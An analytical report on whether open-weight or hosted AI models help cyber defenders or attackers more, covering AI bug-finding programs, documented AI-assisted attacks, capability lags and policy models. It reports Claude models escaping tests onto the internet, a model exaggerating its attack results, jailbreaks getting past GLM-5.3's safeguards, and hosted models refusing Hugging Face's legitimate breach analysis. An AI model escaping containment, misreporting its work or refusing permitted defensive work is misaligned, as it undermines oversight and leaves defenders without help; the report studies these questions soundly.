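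The two companies also write that open weights alone do not determine how risky an AI system is. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, disagrees and says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". He goes too far if he means that every open model is riskier than every hosted one, since a small open translation model is less dangerous than a hosted model that can break into computer networks. But when a developer is choosing between hosting and publishing a particular model, publishing removes controls on misuse, and the developer needs some benefit to justify that.

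On December 1, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and other companies for testing models and correcting weaknesses through further training. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI, and the tools are available on GitHub. This is about as close as open models have come to Raymond's community of testers and co-developers. The tools are too new to have much of a record, but they could well improve the models that careful companies run.

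### Hosted models also fail

Supporters of open models reply that closed models are not safe either. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter point out that intruders can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and the models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

There is good evidence for much of this. The faulty version of GPT-4o was a hosted model. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, but it noticed because it could monitor them, and it banned the accounts. Theft could be worse than publication in one respect, because criminals or a foreign government that stole a hosted model's weights would have full access to a model that most defenders could not use. Still, theft might never happen, whereas publishing the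 weights is certain to make them available to the same people.

Hosting also makes everyone depend on one company's judgment. The company can withdraw a model that a customer relies on, or refuse a legitimate request because it resembles an attack. Refusals of this kind led Hugging Face to turn to open models when it investigated its own breach.

These are good reasons not to assume that a hosted model is safe, but they don't show that outsiders can repair an open one. When OpenAI found the fault in GPT-4o, it could at least correct it for everybody.

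### Two arguments for open access

The argument for open access is weaker when it claims that outside scrutiny will make the model itself safe. Outsiders can find some of a model's faults and fix them in their own copies, but they can't fix the copy on a fraudster's computer.

The stronger form of the argument is that many defenders who have the model will use it to repair other software. They don't need to understand the weights to do this. A hospital engineer could use an open model to look for flaws in the code that runs the hospital's scanners, check that a suspected flaw is real, and report it to the manufacturer. The patch would be ordinary code, which people can read and test, and the hospital would want to install it.

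According to The Decoder, even Amodei accepts that open models strengthen defenders. But an attacker can use the same model to search the same scanner code, and he doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a patch. The stronger argument depends on how many defenders do this work, and on whether the hospital gets the patch before the attacker gets in. It also requires a reason why the engineer would be worse off with a hosted model, which could do the same search.

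## What AI bug-finding has done for defenders and attackers

In 2025 and 2026, AI models found thousands of flaws in real software, so the stronger argument for open access now has evidence behind it. The totals need careful reading, because a reported flaw may not exist, and finding a real one protects no one until someone writes a patch and users install it. Companies count installations less often than any other step.

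### DARPA's contest and Google's Big Sleep

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems that had to find and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in copies of widely used open source programs, so it knew what there was to find. It reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them.

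The contest was easier than real maintenance in some ways. In some tasks, a system received a recent change to a program and only had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. DARPA could also test each patch against a flaw it already understood, whereas a maintainer has to consider what else the patch might break. The results don't cover what happened after the systems wrote the patches. The teams published their systems as open source, but the systems relied mostly on hosted models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

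Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on what it learns. It has reported far fewer flaws, but in two cases the benefit to users is unusually clear. In 2024 Google gave it recent changes to the database program SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes. It found a flaw that SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before the code reached an official release, so users didn't need to install a fix. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Outsiders can't check Google's intelligence about the attackers, and earlier studies suggest that it is uncommon for defenders and attackers to find the same flaw.

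The following month Google announced the first 20 flaws that Big Sleep had reported in open source projects. The agent had found and reproduced each one itself, but a person checked every report before Google sent it. That check matters to the people who receive the reports, but it takes a lot of work when there are thousands of reports.

### Mythos and Firefox

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for bugs. Anthropic also used the model to search open source programs. It did not release the model to the public because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

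The best results so far are from Firefox. Shortly before Glasswing began, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, spent two weeks scanning nearly 6,000 of the browser's files. Of its 112 reports, 22 described real vulnerabilities, including 14 that Mozilla rated high-severity. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla therefore had to review about five reports for each vulnerability. With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and rated 180 of them high-severity. Firefox installs most of its updates automatically, so these patches probably reached most users within weeks.

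The increase from 22 to 271 came from both Mythos and the system Mozilla had built around it. That system, based on Mozilla's existing fuzzing equipment, wrote test cases, ran them on many machines at once, discarded duplicates and passed the rest to the people who write and release patches. The published figures don't separate the model's contribution from the system's, so they don't show that Mythos is more than ten times as good.

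The security specialist Bruce Schneier is more skeptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic has not released the details needed to check its data. The complaint about the data is fair. His claim about the model is harder to accept without qualification, since AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. But breaking into a network, which those simulations test, is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in source code.

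Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. Its engineers saw in the logs that the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's protected area by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. A count of repaired flaws would not reflect the benefit of that redesign, just as it did not reflect the benefit of OpenBSD's protections against memory errors.

### What happened to the open source reports

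Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos and other Claude models have found in open source software. The May figures come from its first update and from a copy of its dashboard that Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, circulated the next day. The latest figures are on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
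| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches users installed | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row counts every distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it, following the definition in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic can't hire reviewers fast enough to keep up, and it has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

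The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and others describe flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave alone. But Anthropic can clearly find flaws faster than these projects can fix them.

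Some coverage gives a much lower number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217, a figure from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted the individual findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 is Anthropic's own total. Nobody outside the company can reconcile the two. VulnCheck separately found 442 published vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure", but that total includes flaws that nobody has reported to the maintainers, who therefore can't fix them.

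VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The ledger also listed about 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September. VulnCheck blames Anthropic for holding findings so long that other people reported the same flaws first. According to VulnCheck, for example, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If most of the duplicates are of this kind, searchers using AI now find the same flaws much more often than the bug hunters of 2017 did, and repairs would remove more of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large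 batches, and some duplicates may be single flaws that the model reported twice, as Google's machines did in Chrome's records.

Only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities are known to have been used in real attacks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a low figure is unsurprising, since attackers exploited only about 1 percent of all the vulnerabilities published in 2025 by the end of that year. We would also expect a low figure if defenders had found these flaws first.

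The companies in Glasswing report finding far more, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the number of organizations at 33 and the patches released so far at over 9,300. That is about 7 patches for every 100 vulnerabilities, although one patch can fix several. Even companies with large security teams seem to be finding flaws much faster than they fix them.

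### Can smaller open models find the same flaws?

These results came entirely or mostly from hosted models, so they support open access only if models that anyone can download do similar work. Hugging Face expected that smaller models could match Mythos because it attributed Mythos's success to the whole system around the model, including computing power and software for testing suspected flaws, but it did not test this.

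AISLE tested several smaller models on code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. It reported that even small open-weight models recognized a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for them. A model that can spot a mistake in one page of code may still fail to find that page among a hundred thousand others, and may also report mistakes on pages that have none.

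Pesoli and colleagues explain why repeating a known discovery is much easier than making it. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings. The run that produced the best-known finding cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, each finding cost roughly $400 to $800, not counting the cost of checking it. A test that starts from the file containing the flaw leaves out most of this expense. A fair comparison would give an open model and Mythos the same large program and the same budget, with no hints, and count the confirmed flaws and the false reports.

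A less capable model could still be useful to the hospital engineer with the scanner code. Pesoli and colleagues think the case for open models is most convincing for particular jobs, such as a first pass through the code, drafting patches, or examining private code that a company can't send to an outside provider. The last is probably the engineer's best reason to prefer an open model, since the manufacturer may forbid the hospital to share the code. The smaller model will cost less to run, but the hospital has to pay someone to check what it reports.

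### The cost of checking reports

Pesoli and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let C_G be the cost of generating reports, C_V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and π the share that turn out to be real. Then

cost per confirmed flaw = (C_G + C_V) / (N × π).

A model that costs less to run can make each confirmed flaw more expensive to find if it produces more false reports. Of the 112 reports on Firefox, 22 were real vulnerabilities. If the model cost $5,000 to run and an expert spent an hour on each report at $150 an hour, checking would cost $16,800 and each confirmed flaw would cost about $990. If another model cost half as much to run and found the same 22 flaws but made twice as many reports, checking would cost $33,600 and each confirmed flaw would cost about $1,640.

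In a company, the same organization bears both C_G and C_V and would notice both. In open source, the person who runs the model bears C_G, but much of C_V falls on a maintainer, who may be a volunteer working evenings and weekends. The sender therefore has little reason to send only good reports.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices, and he has dealt with bad AI-written bug reports for longer than most. He said in 2025 that only about one in 20 of the security reports curl received that year had described a real vulnerability, and that many of the rest were AI-written nonsense. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties, partly to remove the incentive to send such reports. But Stenberg has praised the work of a researcher who used several AI tools carefully and, in September 2025, sent curl a long list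 of suspected mistakes that led to about 50 fixes.

Mythos did less well on curl. According to Garrity, its first test produced five reports, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to projects that sign up. VulnCheck says that of the first 34 published reports, curl decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six that were, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. So only about a quarter of the reports that curl had assessed were real vulnerabilities.

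That is far below the 94.2 percent on Anthropic's dashboard. The two figures measure different things, because the outside firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers would decline to fix it, and they never reviewed the reports that went out directly. Curl is also an unusually hard target because its developers have tested it heavily for years, and the share of mistaken reports rises as a program has fewer real flaws left to find. A neglected program might have a larger share of correct reports, but it would have fewer people to deal with them.

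Good reports still create work. A maintainer has to find out whether an attacker could reach the flaw and which versions have it, then write a fix that doesn't break other people's software and prepare a release. Anthropic says a severe flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly. It has since said it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that the company was also committing $35 million to open source security in credits, which can help maintainers check reports with AI but don't pay them for their time.

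### AI in real attacks

Most evidence about how attackers use AI comes from companies that host models, because they can read their customers' requests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The evidence that Claude did much of the work is good, because Anthropic had these requests on its own servers. Anthropic did not publicly name the criminal or the victims.

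In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation, in which attackers directed Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, although Claude had also exaggerated its results and reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the operation, but it published little technical evidence that other researchers could check, and some of them complained. Its attribution to the Chinese state is therefore less well supported than its description of what Claude did.

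In the best documented case involving an open-weight model, malicious software sent to Ukrainian officials queried Alibaba's Qwen while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team described the software in July 2025 and attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence. Google later made the same attribution, which is stronger than most because two organizations had looked at the software. But the attackers used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off, instead of downloading it, so even this case doesn't show what attackers do with full access.

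Another case shows why such reports need checking. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype that New York University researchers had made for a study, and it had not been used to attack anyone.

More recent cases suggest that models are doing more of the work in attacks. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes JadePuffer, an operation from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out entirely by itself. The paper also mentions an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in which someone used a freely available, open source program for directing AI agents. Both cases come from other people's reports. The Thai case is not evidence about open weights either,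 because such a program can direct a hosted model as well as an open one.

Some break-ins involved no criminal. OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's *Security* page lists three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet from a test and accessed real systems. These admissions are fairly strong evidence of what the models can do, because they were embarrassing for the companies.

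After reviewing several years of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Happe and colleagues concluded that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information and writing deceptive messages, and rarely to attempt new kinds of attack. These reports may understate the misuse of open models, because a provider can't see someone running a downloaded model on their own computer, and the victim usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used. The small number of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

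### Why small targets may become profitable

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same point as Murphy and Stone, that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected small organizations. Attackers have had to choose between careful manual attacks on valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands of targets at once. AI agents could make it practical to carry out careful attacks on thousands of targets.

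Suppose trying to break into a dental practice's computers takes a skilled criminal a week, which he values at $4,000. He succeeds one time in five and makes $10,000 when he does. On average he earns $2,000 for $4,000 of work, so he leaves dentists alone. Now suppose an AI agent can make an attempt for $20, but succeeds only one time in 100. The average attempt earns $100, a profit of $80. If the criminal sends the agent after 10,000 practices, he makes about $800,000 and about 100 practices suffer a break-in.

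Zhuo and colleagues stress that the agent in this example is far worse at hacking than the criminal. Its mistakes and invented facts hardly matter to someone who can fail 99 times and still profit. The practices would have to push the agent's success rate below one in 500 before the attacks stopped being profitable. They apply the same reasoning to software. Developing an exploit used to cost about the same whether a program had a thousand users or a million, so attackers preferred popular programs. If the cost falls far enough, obscure and poorly maintained programs become worth attacking too.

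They also expect agents to read a victim's files after a break-in and work out what would be most damaging to reveal, which would make each successful attack more profitable. But a criminal still has to collect the money and avoid arrest, and AI doesn't obviously make those tasks 200 times cheaper. Pesoli and colleagues add that attackers look for the cheapest method that works, often a stolen password. If so, cheaper bug-finding will increase attacks by less than the example suggests.

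Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2025 that costs also favor attackers, because defenders have to protect everything while attackers can choose their targets. Suppose a company uses 1,000 programs, and having a model search each one costs $100. The company has to spend $100,000 to search them all. If one program in 20 has a flaw that an attacker could use, an attacker who picks programs at random will find such a flaw after about 20 searches on average, for $2,000. A cheaper model reduces both bills, but the company still pays 50 times as much as the attacker.

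The ratio improves for defenders if they share the work. Thousands of companies use OpenSSL, and one search followed by one patch can protect them all. Common open source software gives defenders this advantage even if the model that does the searching is closed. The advantage disappears if only one company uses the program or nobody installs the patch. Defenders can also give the model the source code, the tests and the details of how they use a program, which attackers often lack.

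Zhang adds that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to let them run freely on important systems. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's computer, the attacker loses one target, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it, the agent has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. He also cites an early poll of experts by Potter and colleagues in 2025, which suggested a growing view that AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term. Happe and colleagues reached the same view in 2026. The poll recorded experts' expectations before Mythos existed, so it should count for less than the results since then.

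Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build AI agents that can hack, to learn what attackers will do. They think attempts to keep such abilities from criminals will fail, partly because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. They would confine the new agents to audited test networks rather than publish them, and use what they learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

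### Who has gained so far

Well-staffed software projects have benefited considerably from AI bug-finding. Mozilla could check hundreds of reports, write the patches and send them to users automatically, and it removed flaws that a patient attacker might otherwise have found. Companies that repair their own code can also patch it quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers of open source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. However, the Glasswing survey suggests that many large companies still have a long list of repairs to make.

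For poorly staffed projects, AI bug-finding has probably done more harm than good so far, or close to it. These projects have gained some valuable reports and a few hundred patches. But they have also received a great many bad reports, and the flaws described in the good ones stay open until somebody has time to fix them. In the meantime, anyone with a similar model may find those flaws. There is little public evidence that attackers have done so on a large scale, but secret attacks could easily go unnoticed for months.

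Attackers have mainly gained speed and the ability to target more victims. Organizations that patch late are the most exposed to this and have gained the least from AI bug-finding.

Giving more people a capable model would produce more bug reports, and small projects already have too many. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on an open source program should search it for flaws themselves, confirm each one and send the maintainer a tested patch with the report. They would judge the result by accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time. A company could do this with an open model or a hosted one.

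## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

A company can use a hosted model to search its software for vulnerabilities only if the model's developer allows it. Anthropic and OpenAI now withhold their most capable hacking models from most customers. The delay premise is that this hurts defenders more than attackers, because a well-funded attacker will find something equivalent elsewhere. How much either side loses depends on how soon an equivalent appears, most likely as an open-weight model.

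### AISI's measurements of the open-weight lag

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier hosted models. It first gave all the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst with no security training could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

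GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best hosted models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models' ability to attack simulated company networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best hosted models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's overall range of four to seven months slightly understates its lag.

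AISI gave the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The test also doesn't show whether a model that stalls partway through an attack can't hack the next machine or has lost track of a long job.

In AISI's earlier tests, open models from January to September 2025 trailed by six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that AISI has not published the results for individual models behind the earlier figure, so the size of the change is hard to check.

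The open models were also cheaper to run.

| What AISI priced | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long network run | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One long network run | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| A task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

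The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because a cheap run that stalls early is poor value. All the figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. The figures also leave out the cost of the people who direct the model and check its work.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them. Its test networks, however, had no defenders watching, no security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned against using the current lag to predict future ones. In April, two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and the July results did not show whether open models would make the same jump.

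### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and a moving frontier

The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the best hosted models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so six and seven times.

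The gap was wider on a test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets attackers run any code of their choice. The best hosted models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The two agencies did not estimate how many months these gaps represent. They had also switched off the hosted models' safeguards, so a paying customer would have got less help from those models.

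Other estimates of the lag differ, partly because they measure different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of subjects, while AISI found a lag of five months on short cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. CAISI's view in a separate report on GLM-5.2 is closer to AISI's. It thought the model was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

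In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Mythos Preview on at least one skill. Anthropic had both models try to build complete exploits for the same Chrome flaws, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this skill was four to five months.

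*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports these tests, presents Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders until such models arrived. Anthropic, where the tests were run, has an obvious interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile and that a free competitor is dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, based on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag would put open-weight models in August level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up at building exploits while remaining behind at other parts of an attack.

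Hosted models have since improved again. AISI built a harder simulated network, with modern protections and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run with the newer Astra model cost $168. Among its many caveats, AISI noted that the models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind hosted ones, one could have similar abilities by the middle of 2027.

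### What a release adds for each group

A lag of some months affects everyone who lacks the hosted model, but not equally. Commey's paper models mathematically how much each of three groups loses. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign one. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and hospitals that would use the model for protection. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

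Suppose that group i finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_i per year, so its average wait is 1/λ_i years. A group that has searched for a year without success then has the same expected further wait as a group that has just started. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which gives an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, which gives about 17 months.

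The chance that a group still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λ_i·t). If the developer had released the model at the start, the group would have had it for certain. Release therefore makes a difference only in the cases where the group would otherwise have nothing. If having the model is worth q to the group, release adds on average

q × e^(−λ_i·t).

After one year, if the model is equally useful to everyone, the results are as follows.

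| Group | Chance it has a substitute anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to zero | nearly q |

The first two rows support the delay premise. Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because the attackers are more likely to have found a substitute by then. Commey proves that this holds at any date, as long as the attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do and the model is equally useful to both. But release helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would have had almost no other way to gain the ability.

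These numbers measure ability, but the damage prevented or caused depends on how people use it. Suppose the full q would prevent $10 million of damage in defenders' hands, cause $8 million in sophisticated attackers' hands and cause $1 million in opportunists' hands. Release then prevents about $5 million of damage and causes about $4.1 million, so it reduces damage overall. If opportunists would cause $2 million instead, release causes about $5.1 million of damage and slightly increases the total, even before counting any lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall.

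Nobody knows the real values. Happe and colleagues argue that the skill needed to use offensive tools has dropped sharply, which would raise the figure for opportunists. The model may also be more useful to one side than the other. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more for attackers because the model is five times as useful to them. In another, defenders find substitutes much faster, and release adds almost four times as much for attackers as for defenders.

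The baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are Commey's assumptions, and the lag that AISI measured can't replace them because it is the time between two release dates. A criminal group could get a usable model sooner than that if it steals the weights, or later if it can't run them.

A larger problem is that Commey assumes each group finds its substitute independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders all got the same substitute on the same day, so the important difference became who could use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can easily supply but a small hospital would have to rent. Commey also tried a version of the model in which each group needs time to put published weights to use. With the other values at their baseline, immediate release then beat a defender-first window only if defenders were quicker than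 sophisticated attackers, which would be difficult for organizations that take months to install a patch.

Commey also ranks four policies by their overall effect on society, including benefits such as privacy and competition. With the baseline values, a defender-first window followed by public release does best, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Keeping the model hosted comes third, and immediate release with minimal restrictions comes last. Commey then varies 13 of the assumptions together, testing 2,048 combinations.

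| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% |
| Hosted only | 18.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, as Commey warns, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Hosting did best in 32.3 percent of combinations when he widened the ranges, and in 7.7 percent when he narrowed them. It is more useful to know that the answer depends strongly on how much opportunistic misuse there is. Hosting did best in only 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 percent of those with the most.

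Release with safeguards does well partly because Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. Commey reasons that a casual user may not bother to remove them, even though an expert can. That figure seems high for current models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. A casual user may not even need a technique, since other people post altered models with the refusals already removed.

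### The chance that a defender-first window works

Commey counts a defender-first window as successful if the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public.

Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders finish their work, λ_S the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish in a brief moment dt around time t is μ·e^(−μt)·dt. The chance that attackers still have nothing at that time is e^(−λ_S·t). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from the start of the window to its end gives

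∫₀^τ μ·e^(−μt)·e^(−λ_S·t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose the selected defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 per year, and the window also lasts six months, so τ is 0.5 years. Both values are illustrative (Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5). With his attacker rate of 0.95 per year, the fraction is 0.68, the bracket is 0.77, and the chance of success is about 52 percent.

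| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| The window lasts a year | 64% |
| Defenders work twice as fast (μ = 4) | 74% |
| Defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) | 18% |
| Attackers find a substitute in six months on average (λ_S = 2) | 43% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the length of the window. Even a window that never closed would succeed only 68 percent of the time, because attackers might still find a substitute first. The fourth row could describe the makers of hospital scanners, who have to test and approve every change. A developer would therefore get more from its window by paying for patches and helping people install them than by postponing the public release another six months.

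The formula treats protection as a single job that defenders either finish or don't. In practice, defenders patch flaws gradually, and most of the flaws that the Glasswing companies had found were probably still unpatched when GLM-5.3 appeared. The formula also assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

Published security fixes are another leak, and a harder one to stop, because attackers with a weaker model can study them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had put in its public code but had not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to produce working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, with about $1,000 worth of computing. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer.

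If a gap of days or weeks between publishing a fix and delivering it is dangerous for Firefox, which updates automatically, it is probably more dangerous for programs whose users install patches by hand. Publishing and delivering a fix at nearly the same time would help, but this is difficult for projects that develop in public.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own breach

The best-known case of a restriction delaying a defender happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders left a record of more than 17,000 events, too many for the security team to read quickly, so the team asked hosted AI models to analyze them. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The team then ran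 GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without having to send the stolen credentials or other sensitive records outside the company.

Fortune (2026) reported that this choice of model received even more attention than the attack. A Chinese open model had helped an American company when American hosted models would not.

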